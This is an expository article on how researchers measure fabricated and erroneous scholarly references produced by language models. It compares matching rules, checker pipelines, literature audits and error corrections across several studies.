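# Benchmarking language models on scholarly references: test design and comparison across vendors

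## Background: how models produce references and how researchers reach the models

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Many researchers now use them to find literature. A model asked for papers on a topic will usually return a list in correct bibliographic form, but some of the works may not exist. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and which models do it most. Their figures vary widely because both the models and the tests differ.

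### References and the databases that record them

A scholarly reference identifies a work by its title, authors, year, venue (the journal, conference or book in which it appeared) and, for most recent articles, digital object identifier (DOI). A DOI is a permanent string that a publisher registers for one work. Any of these details can be wrong while the others are right. A fabricated reference is worse because the work itself does not exist.

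Several public databases record these details, so anyone can check a reference without having read the work. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs. OpenAlex is an open catalogue with broader coverage of open-access work and preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Semantic Scholar is an academic search engine strong in computer science and biomedicine, and DBLP covers only computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked references from ten models by querying Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar in turn. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a local copy of DBLP and reached Google Scholar through a commercial proxy. No database covers everything, so a missing record does not by itself prove that a reference is fabricated.

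### Recall and search

A model can produce a reference from information stored in its parameters during training (recall), or it can search after receiving a request and write the reference from the results.

When a model recalls a reference, it generates the text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, rather than looking it up in a stored list of papers. Bibliographic form is so regular that the result looks right whether or not the work exists. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing, in which Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases. One of the references it returned was to a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the surnames come from a real paper, the opening of the title comes from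 another, and the journal is real. The rest of the title and the volume and page numbers do not match any real paper.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) classes references among "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that no rule can derive. A model that has seen enough English can spell a word it has rarely met because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern determines who wrote a particular article or on which page it begins. If the training text did not contain such a fact often enough, the model cannot work it out from the rest of the text.

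Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into an inequality. They imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Write *m* for the share of statements that this procedure missorts, and |V| for the number of valid statements. The share of falsehoods in what the model generates is then bounded from below:

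error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and the authors argue that it is small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a reference has vastly more wrong combinations of names, titles, years and pages, so for references the term is close to zero. That leaves twice the sorting error. A model that cannot tell true from false in some domain missorts close to half the statements, so nearly everything it generates there will be false.

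It follows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Most scholarly papers attract few citations, so many references are probably also rare in the training text and prone to the same kind of error.

Niimi's experiment fits this account. He had GPT-4.1, without search, recommend five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science, and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some detail wrong, and 17 matched no known work. Among the real papers, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the generated record matched the true one (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Beyond roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word. The correlation is strong, although the sample is small and citation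 count is only a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text.

Models recall some details of a reference less reliably than others. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected about 108,000 references from nine models with downloadable weights, all working without search. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the best of the nine, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave the right title in 40% of cases, the right authors in 13%, and every field correctly in 8%. These models are fairly small, so the percentages are little evidence of how a large commercial model would perform.

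A model could still decline to answer when its recall is weak. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to their paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, so it scores slightly lower on accuracy alone. Fabrication is therefore not inevitable, even from recall, but a model that avoids it must sometimes return fewer references than the user wanted.

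When a search tool adds a page or database record to the model's input, the model only has to copy the reference details rather than recall them. Xu and colleagues' general statement that language models "do not look up references" therefore holds for recall but not for a model with a working search tool. Search can still miss the right paper, and the model can still copy a detail wrongly or add a reference from recall to fill out the list. The finished reference doesn't show whether it came from search or recall.

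### One request, typed and scripted

Suppose a psychologist wants ten papers on sleep and memory and types the request into ChatGPT. The website or app she uses is a chat interface, and its vendor has already chosen most of the settings, including which version of the model answers and whether it can search the web. The vendor may also put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before anything the user types. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the ones that Claude's apps add to every conversation, and notes that updates to them do not apply to the company's API.

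An API is the programming interface through which software sends requests to a model. A colleague of the psychologist who wants ten papers on each of two hundred topics would use one, because he can write a script that sends the requests and saves the replies. The script has to name a model and enable any other features he wants, such as web search in OpenAI's API. He could also use an aggregator, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models through a single API. One aggregator, OpenRouter, offers its own web search tool.

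A model's configuration for a run consists of its version, the instructions, the search and reasoning settings, and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of words is. Native search is the search system that a vendor builds into its product or API. A reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and it can also affect search. OpenAI describes a simple mode in which the model just passes the user's query to the search tool, and another in which a reasoning model manages the search itself.

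So the psychologist may receive ten references that her app found on the web, while her colleague's script, which sends the same sentence to a model of the same name, receives ten that the model produced from memory. Naser collected his data through each model's API and chose models that could answer without retrieval, so his results are a better guide to the colleague's list than to the psychologist's.

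### The first measurements

The best-known early figures come from the chat interface and appear in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind assigned to American first-year students, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. They opened a new conversation for each topic and asked for at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references in the 84 reviews, using Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat, publishers' sites and other sources. They counted a work as real if they found one whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched. For each apparent fabrication, they also browsed the relevant issue of the journal.

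By this rule, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. The fabricated share of journal article references fell from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4, but for book chapters it was 70% with both models. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors, usually a wrong number.

Walters and Wilder doubted that word prediction alone could explain the pattern, because they would have expected it to get every reference wrong. They suggested that the software might recognise some bibliographic text and copy it exactly. Niimi's later result makes that suggestion unnecessary, because prediction alone can reproduce a heavily cited record almost perfectly and still garble an obscure one.

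Both models were superseded long ago, and OpenAI's documentation for web search now recommends gpt-6.2-astra. People still quote the 2023 percentages, but researchers are unlikely to use either model today. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* later tested the default version of the app with prompts drawn from orthopaedic guidelines. Of the 2,736 references the app produced, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. The topics, prompts and web access all differed from those of 2023, so the drop from 18% to 7% does not cleanly measure progress between models.

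### Fabricated references in the literature

Whether this matters outside a test depends on what authors do with the reference lists they receive. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in these collections for 2025 alone.

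They did not get the figure of 146,932 by identifying that many fabricated references. They first searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news stories, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if they found a clear record of it or consistent signs that several papers had cited it.

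References still unmatched after these steps are not necessarily fabricated, because some real works are missing from every index and some titles are garbled by the time they are searched. Such failures also occurred before language models, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of references went unmatched in the baseline years and 1.4% did so now, they would estimate that 0.4% were hallucinated. Their estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

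| Collection | References examined, all years | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The annual total assumes that the trend held to the end of the year. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two thirds of the August count. The authors have evidently scaled the sample up to the whole archive, because 8,140 citations at a rate of 0.27% implies about three million references that month, about ten times the sample's monthly average.

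The method cannot identify which references are fabricated or prove that a language model produced any one of them. The evidence that language models are the main cause is the timing and a correlation across arXiv subfields between signs of machine-assisted writing and unmatched references (r = 0.44). Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because they test only whether the title exists. The Google Scholar step can also lower the total, because a fabricated title that several papers have copied from one another can pass as real.

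Topaz and colleagues published a separate, stricter audit in *The Lancet*. They checked about 97 million biomedical references that had a DOI or a PubMed number and found 4,046 fabricated ones, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The count is far smaller, as one would expect from a method that confirms cases one by one and skips references without an identifier. The trend is the same, with one paper in 2,828 containing a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

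These audits measure what enters the literature, whereas a benchmark measures what a given model produces. The two quantities are related, roughly, by a product:

fabricated share of the literature ≈ share of references taken from models × share of those that are fabricated × share of the fabrications that survive checking

A benchmark estimates the middle factor, the rate at which models fabricate references, while an audit measures only the product. If models fabricated one reference in ten, arXiv's 0.39% could mean that authors took 3.9% of their references from models and checked none of them, or that they took 39% and caught nine fabrications in ten. The product can rise even while models improve, if enough more people use them. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in 2025 despite better reasoning and retrieval, but this is not evidence that the models of 2025 fabricated more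 than those of 2023. The audit also cannot rank vendors, because a published paper seldom records which model suggested a reference.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in one project, using the same software to look up references. They asked thirteen models for references in computer science, and between 14.23% and 94.93% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. They also ran the software on 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on machine learning and security. They checked the 2,530 references it flagged by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000 of the full set.

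## What counts as a wrong reference

A figure such as the 14.23% that Xu and colleagues measured for their best model depends on their rule for judging a reference invalid. Other researchers use different rules, so the same reference can pass under one and fail under another. The rules differ partly because a reference can be wrong in several different ways.

### Four kinds of failure

A fabricated reference names a work that does not exist. A paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, but Xu and colleagues could not find that article in any major database.

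A corrupted reference names a real work but gets one or more details wrong. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017. A reference that dates it 2018 is corrupted, though a reader will still find the paper.

A DOI or link can also lead to a different work from the one the reference describes, whether or not the described work exists. This does more harm when the described work is invented, because a reader who clicks the link sees a real paper and may not check that it matches the reference.

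A miscitation is a reference to a real work that does not support the claim it accompanies. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the citing sentence with the passage it relies on and distinguishes nine kinds of mismatch. For example, the sentence may give a figure of 50% where the source has 30%, or extend a finding about Twitter to all social media. Human authors make these mistakes too, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature that put the error rate at 25.4%. A generation test that asks only for a list of references cannot detect miscitation, because the list contains no claims.

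The line between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one is not sharp. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. Google Scholar and DBLP had no such title, but a longer manual search turned up a paper by the same authors at the same conference, "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", with a long subtitle. They classed this as an error in a real reference. Of the 739 invalid references they confirmed in published papers, 136 were errors of this sort and 603 were untraceable. An untraceable reference is not necessarily fabricated. One of the 603 appears only in other papers' reference lists, and Xu and colleagues suspect that such references may point to internal or restricted documents.

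### A hundred references from one conference

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated references from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 of the conference's papers for references that its tool could not verify. Its staff then checked the references the tool flagged. Working alone, Ansari gave each fabricated reference one code for its most noticeable fault and another for a secondary fault.

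| Category | Meaning | Main fault | Secondary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers all invented | 66% | 1% |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details mixed | 27% | 3% |
| Identifier hijacking | A working DOI or link that leads to another paper | 4% | 29% |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2% | 4% |
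| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that matches no real work | 1% | 63% |

The secondary codes matter most for identifiers. A link to the wrong paper was the main fault in only four references, but it was a main or secondary fault in 33. A checker that tested only whether the link works would have passed all 33.

Every reference in Ansari's study received two codes, so all 100 were bound to fail in more than one way, which Ansari presents as a critical finding. The categories also overlap. Nearly any fabricated reference has a plausible title that matches no real work, which is the definition of semantic hallucination. Some examples of total fabrication name real journals and conferences, and one has a working link to an unrelated preprint, although the category is supposed to mean no overlap with any real work.

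"Partial attribute corruption" also does not match the definition of a corrupted reference above. One example is clearly a corrupted reference, since it cites a real paper on testing multistep reasoning but omits two authors, adds another, and gives the wrong conference and year. Another example lists nine power engineers who did publish together in 2020, but the title, volume and page range are all wrong. One could call this a badly damaged reference to their real paper or an invention with real names attached, and Ansari concedes that the boundary can be ambiguous.

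Ansari infers from the 66% that language models "default to invention, not corruption". The sample cannot support this, because GPTZero collected references it could not verify, and a real paper with a wrong page number would rarely be among them. Niimi checked every reference that one model returned and found far more corrupted references than fabricated ones.

### Three rules and a composite score

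Xu and colleagues look only at the title. They count the edits needed to turn the cited title into the closest title found, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. In the usual form of this measure,

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

A reference is valid if the similarity exceeds 0.9. The check excludes authors, year and venue because its purpose is to find works that cannot be traced rather than mistakes in the details of real ones.

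Naser combines three details:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title overlap + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more is a confirmed match, and one from 65 to 79 is a probable match. He counts only confirmed matches as real in his headline rates, so probable matches count as hallucinations.

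The third rule counts a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year are wrong. It comes from *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024), which used eleven published reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. In 2023 the researchers gave the reviews' inclusion criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and asked for suitable trials. By this rule, 39.6% of the references from GPT-3.5 were hallucinated, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard.

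The rule doesn't require a correct DOI. Among the accepted GPT-4 references, 84 had their DOI checked, and only 17 of those DOIs were correct. If the rule had also required a correct DOI, about 85% of GPT-4's references would have counted as wrong.

A composite score measures how wrong a reference is instead of marking it right or wrong. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, consulted librarians and physicians and chose seven items to score. An error in the title, journal, authors or DOI adds two points, and an error in the date, link or relevance to the request adds one. The total runs from 0 (no errors) to 11. A missing item counts as an error, so a missing DOI adds as many points as an invented title.

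They tried the score on six chatbots, asking each for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and Bing each had a median score of 11, and Perplexity had 7. Elicit and SciSpace, two literature search tools, each had 1. Bard returned no references.

SciSpace's 100 references had no errors in title, journal, authors or date, and few in DOI or link, but 60 counted as irrelevant because the keywords of the request did not appear in the paper's title, abstract or keywords. Its median "hallucination score" of 1 therefore comes almost entirely from real papers that were off topic. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, a 2026 study, adapts the score by dropping relevance and the link and giving one point for each wrong detail. Totals from the two versions are not comparable, even though the scores share a name.

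### One title under each rule

Suppose a model returns "Attention Is All You Want", with the authors and year of "Attention Is All You Need", and the checker finds the real paper as the closest record. The titles share four of their six distinct words, so the overlap is 4/6. Naser's score is 100 × (0.6 × 4/6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 80, which is exactly enough for a confirmed match.

Turning "Need" into "Want" takes four edits in a title of 25 characters, counting spaces. The similarity is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84, so Xu and colleagues would reject the reference. Chelli and colleagues would find one error, in the title, and accept the reference.

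All three verdicts reverse if the model instead gives the true title but the wrong authors and year. Naser's score falls to 60, too low even for a probable match. Xu and colleagues would accept the reference because its title similarity is 1. Chelli and colleagues would find two errors and call it hallucinated.

The table adds two further cases and the Reference Hallucination Score, on the assumption that the journal, DOI, link and relevance are all right.

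| Reference returned | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Chelli and colleagues | Aljamaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…All You Want", right authors and year | 0.84, rejected | 80, confirmed | 1 error, accepted | 2 of 11 |
| True title, wrong authors and year | 1.00, accepted | 60, rejected | 2 errors, hallucinated | 3 of 11 |
| True title and year, wrong authors | 1.00, accepted | 80, confirmed | 1 error, accepted | 2 of 11 |
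| True title and authors, wrong year | 1.00, accepted | 80, confirmed | 1 error, accepted | 1 of 11 |

The third row is the most worrying because a reference that credits a famous paper to people who did not write it passes all three rules.

The rules also treat long and short titles differently. If the authors and year are right, Naser's formula accepts a reference with one title word in five replaced, however long the words are. Under the character count, replacing one four-letter word with another makes a reference count as wrong if the title has 25 characters, but not if it has 100, because the similarity is then at least 0.96.

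Naser also used his score to classify models' errors. Of the references counted as hallucinated in his headline rates, he classed 58.3% as "probable real" (65 to 79 points), 31% as "near misses" (50 to 64), 4.7% as "distant chimeras" (30 to 49) and 6.0% as outright fabrications (below 30). He concludes that models mostly distort real papers and seldom invent new ones.

The evidence for the top band is good. He had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of 75 probable matches, and it classified 71 as real. But it classified only 8 of 75 references scoring below 65 points as real, which suggests that most "near misses" are inventions that happen to resemble a real work. An invention can easily become a near miss because the right authors and year earn 40 points, and the title then needs only a sixth of the words in common to bring the total to 50. If the two samples are representative, about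 60% of the references in his headline hallucination count are real works. His 6% and Ansari's 66% for total fabrication differ so much because they are based on different definitions and selections of references.

### Hard cases

Some references are hard to classify even when every fact about them is known.

A model may cite a preprint but give the published version's year. For example, if a paper appears as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022, the model may name the preprint server as the venue but give 2022 as the year. This usually passes under the three main rules. But if Naser's checker finds only the preprint record, the score is already down to 80, and any change of title between the versions lowers it below the passing threshold.

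Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the full bibliographic record of 931 known papers. They count a detail as correct if it matches any citable version of the paper. This avoids penalising a model for citing the preprint, but it also accepts a reference that mixes details from the preprint and the journal version. Having both versions is common in some fields. Of the 250 quantum computing papers they first sampled, 112 did. Even with this rule, when a model gave the preprint's DOI and the reference record had the journal's, the language model they used as a judge classified the DOI as belonging to a different paper, while a human annotator recognised it as another version of the same paper.

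Einstein published "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper" in 1905, and English speakers cite it by its translated title, "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies". If the database holds only the German title, the two titles share no words. Xu and colleagues' rule would reject the English reference, and Naser's would give it 40 points and class it as a distant chimera. Chelli and colleagues' rule would accept it with one error if the checker identified the paper. A benchmark that matches titles automatically will therefore overstate fabrication in fields where much of the literature is not in English.

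In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted its 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The paper still has a title, authors, a year and a DOI, so a correct reference to it passes every rule described here. Whether it is a wrong reference depends on the use. A historian of the affair needs it, but a doctor who asks for evidence on vaccine safety should at least get a warning that it was retracted. A benchmark meant to catch such cases has to check for retractions separately.

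A reference can also be wrong because the paper is real but does not answer the request. Of the 85 GPT-4 references that Chelli and colleagues accepted as real, only 42 were randomised trials, although the prompt had asked only for those. They left relevance out of the hallucination rate and measured it separately, as the share of returned papers that the original reviews had included, which was 13.4% for GPT-4. Separate figures are better than a combined one, because the remedy for an irrelevant paper is a better search, while a fabricated one should be deleted. Relevance still needs measuring, because a model could achieve a hallucination rate of zero by returning the same real paper for every request.

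### Which rule for which use

Title similarity suits an audit of published papers, where the worry is that a cited work does not exist. It needs little enough computation to run on millions of references, and it is unaffected by the slips in names and dates that human authors have always made. People can then check the flagged references by hand. Title similarity is less suitable for comparing models because it cannot detect invented authors under a real title.

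A rule that combines title, author and year works better for a reader who only wants to locate the work. Chelli and colleagues' version requires a human checker, or a good search on more than the title, because someone has to identify the intended paper before counting the reference's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch object that this version groups badly corrupted references with fabricated ones. That may be tolerable when the goal is to find a paper, because a reference with the wrong first author and year is hard to trace even if the paper exists.

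An author pasting a reference into a manuscript needs every detail to be right. Rao and Callison-Burch label each detail as correct, missing, partially correct, fabricated, or substituted from another paper, excluding any that do not apply. The three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, got 83.6% of the details right and fabricated only 1.8%, but just 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. A vendor could therefore describe the same output by the 1.8% of details that were fabricated, and a critic by the 49.1% of records that were not entirely correct.

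Editors must also decide what to do about each bad reference. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, point out that some errors call for correction, some for rejection and some for an admission of uncertainty. They sort references into real, potential and hallucinated, with twelve codes in all. The "potential" class includes nicknames, transliterated names and sources that no scholarly index covers, but the "hallucinated" class includes any reference to a real paper that gets a single detail wrong.

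The label "hallucinated" misleads when researchers apply it to human work. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)*, an audit of computing education papers, recorded 225 errors in author lists that this scheme counts as hallucinated. All the titles matched real publications, and the usual fault was one or more missing authors, a mistake people made long before language models existed.

Two dermatology studies from 2026 count different errors in their "hallucination rate". *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a reference as hallucinated if it does not exist or if two of title, first author and year are wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* classifies real papers with wrong details as "inaccurate" and leaves them out of the rate. A real paper cited with the wrong first author and year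 would raise the rate in the scabies study but not in the rosacea study.

Benchmarks should report each class of reference separately. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, use three classes: valid, partially valid and hallucinated. Under this scheme, Niimi's hundred references include 15 valid, 68 partially valid and 17 hallucinated. A single error rate for the same list could be 17% or 85%, depending on whether the partially valid references count as wrong.

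## How a benchmark decides that a reference exists

Before a checker can apply the matching rules described above, it has to read the reference, search for the work and choose the right record from the results. A failure at any of these steps can make a real paper look invented. An invented paper can also look real because of a bad database record.

### The steps of a check

A 2025 NeurIPS paper cited the untraceable article "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection". Xu and colleagues' software, CiteVerifier, handles such a reference as follows.

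1. GROBID, an open-source parser, splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year.
2. The software looks for the title in a cache, a local store of its own earlier results.
3. It searches a local copy of DBLP and then Google Scholar.
4. If neither has the title, it searches the general web, which can turn up technical reports, preprints and papers too new for the databases.
5. If that fails too, a language model, Qwen3-Flash, reads the original reference again in case GROBID split it wrongly, and the search starts over.
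6. The reference passes as soon as some step finds a title more than 0.9 similar to the cited one. If no step does, it is invalid.

The quickest checks run first, so well-known papers are found early and fabricated references go through every step. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) timed a similar sequence on 982 physics references, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. The search took 6.3 seconds on average for a correct reference and 13.0 seconds for a fabricated one.

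Two other benchmarks use shorter sequences.

| | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the models' replies | Labelled fields | Free text | Labelled fields |
| Databases | DBLP, Google Scholar | Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex |
| If nothing matches | Web search, then a second parse | No further step | Web search by GPT-5.4-mini |
| Check on the checker | 800 labels, by hand | 225 labels, by GPT-4.1-mini | 200 labels, by two experts |

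The models Naser tested answered in ordinary prose and lists, so he used text patterns to find each reference and split it into fields. If a pattern cuts a title in the wrong place, or if all three databases lack the work, no later step checks whether the reference exists.

Chen and colleagues look up the DOI in OpenAlex if the reference has one. Otherwise, they take the top ten results of a title search and choose the best match by title, first author and year. GPT-5.4-mini then searches the web for every reference that OpenAlex did not fully support, and its result replaces the OpenAlex result if the evidence is clear. They added this stage because OpenAlex may hold the published version of a paper that the tested model cites as a preprint, or may not have indexed the work yet.

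Both designs with a fallback recheck only the references they initially reject. Khajavi and colleagues also recheck some apparent matches, using a second model when a link or arXiv number leads to a real paper whose title differs greatly from the cited one. Without this review, their system's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%.

### Why a missing record proves little

It is hard to predict which source will hold a given work. In the physics test, Crossref supplied the chosen record for 28.3% of the references, web search for 26.3% and arXiv for 19.5%. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar together supplied about 6%, partly because Crossref came before them in the sequence. When Khajavi and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

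A lookup can also fail for reasons unrelated to coverage. The server may refuse the request, or the checker may have misread the reference. The identifier may also be unregistered, as are some strings that the Association for Computing Machinery displays as DOIs on real papers.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly misreading can distort a result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November he withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check.

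İlter's first program read the references from PDF files. Extraction often lost the space after a DOI, so the program joined the DOI to the text that followed, failed to find the result and recorded the DOI as invented. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. İlter later traced all 939 supposed phantoms through the papers' source files and found that none was fabricated. Of these, 652 were real works that the surveys had meant to cite, and 208 matched no reference at all. The program also missed all thirteen real fabrications, nine of which were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which it had extracted no citations.

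For the new audit, he separated "not found", meaning that every lookup finished and nothing matched, from "not checked", meaning that a lookup failed or the entry had too little text to search. Only eight of 9,281 references were "not checked", but the number could be much larger in a benchmark that sends many thousands of queries to a rate-limited server. He also reviewed 326 doubtful references himself. Nineteen were real works missing from the indexes he had queried, and 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar documents.

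A test that asks models for references avoids the PDF problem because the replies are text, but gaps in the databases still affect it. Badalova and Mayr ran five ready-made checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand and found that such checkers have both problems.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
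| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools may not hold elsewhere. But even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the real references. If a benchmark used it without further checks and its error rate stayed the same, a model that fabricated nothing would appear to have fabricated more than a quarter of its references.

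A careful human search can supply better evidence than an empty result. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems. They checked the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. *Testing Our Foundations* requires similar positive evidence. It classed a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and some detail was verifiably false, and a second reviewer checked the entries that had no credible publication record. This rule will miss some fabrications and is too slow for the hundreds of thousands of references in a large benchmark, but it is practical for a sample.

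### Phantom records

A checker can make the opposite mistake when a database lists a work that does not exist. Google Scholar includes works found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one such entry, a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips from thermal maps. Several papers cite it, but its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal, and the article is not in the journal's archive. A checker that accepted any Google Scholar entry would count this article as real.

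Wrong titles spread in the same way. Sixteen papers in their collection cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", and Google Scholar counts 220 citations under that title. The correct title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues traced the likely source of the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site where many machine-learning conferences review papers. A model that learned the wrong title from this literature would pass a check against Google Scholar but fail one against the paper's real record.

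A working DOI does not guarantee that the cited publication exists. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open repository that issues DOIs for the files people deposit. The records list invented authors, false publication dates and nonexistent venues. Nearly all of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. A checker that followed the DOI and compared titles would accept a reference to any of these records. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them as of May 2026, so a checker that relied on it would have rejected them all. The right verdict is debatable, because a file with the stated title exists but the publication named in its record does not.

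Fabricated references can also include details from a real paper's record. Two of the thirteen fabrications that İlter confirmed give the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number seems to confirm the reference. In the physics test, 326 references were fabricated but only 195 searches found no candidate, so the search must have returned a record for at least 131 of the fabrications. Comparing each reference with the record found therefore matters as much as the search.

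### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Xu and colleagues hand-checked two random samples from their generation test: 400 references that CiteVerifier had accepted and 400 that it had rejected. All 400 acceptances were right, and so were 392 of the 400 rejections. Of the eight wrongly rejected references, four were sources other than papers, three were poorly indexed works and one came from outside the field.

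An error of 2% looks negligible, but it does not affect every model equally. The software can wrongly reject only a real reference, and the best models return the most real references. Write *f* for the share of real references that the checker rejects, and suppose that its acceptances are all correct, as the sample suggests. Then

measured invalid rate = true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

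true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

In the sample, about 2% of rejected references were real. CiteVerifier rejected almost exactly half of the 331,809 references, so it wrongly rejected about 3,300. That is also about 2% of all the real references, so *f* is about 2% overall. If *f* is 2% for every model, DeepSeek's rate falls by about an eighth, from 14.2% to 12.5%, while Hunyuan's barely changes.

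The pattern reverses if we instead assume that 2% of each model's rejected references are real, because DeepSeek then has few rejections to correct and Hunyuan has many.

| Model (2025 versions) | Measured | If 2% of real references are rejected | If 2% of rejected references are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.2% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 20.2% | 21.4% |
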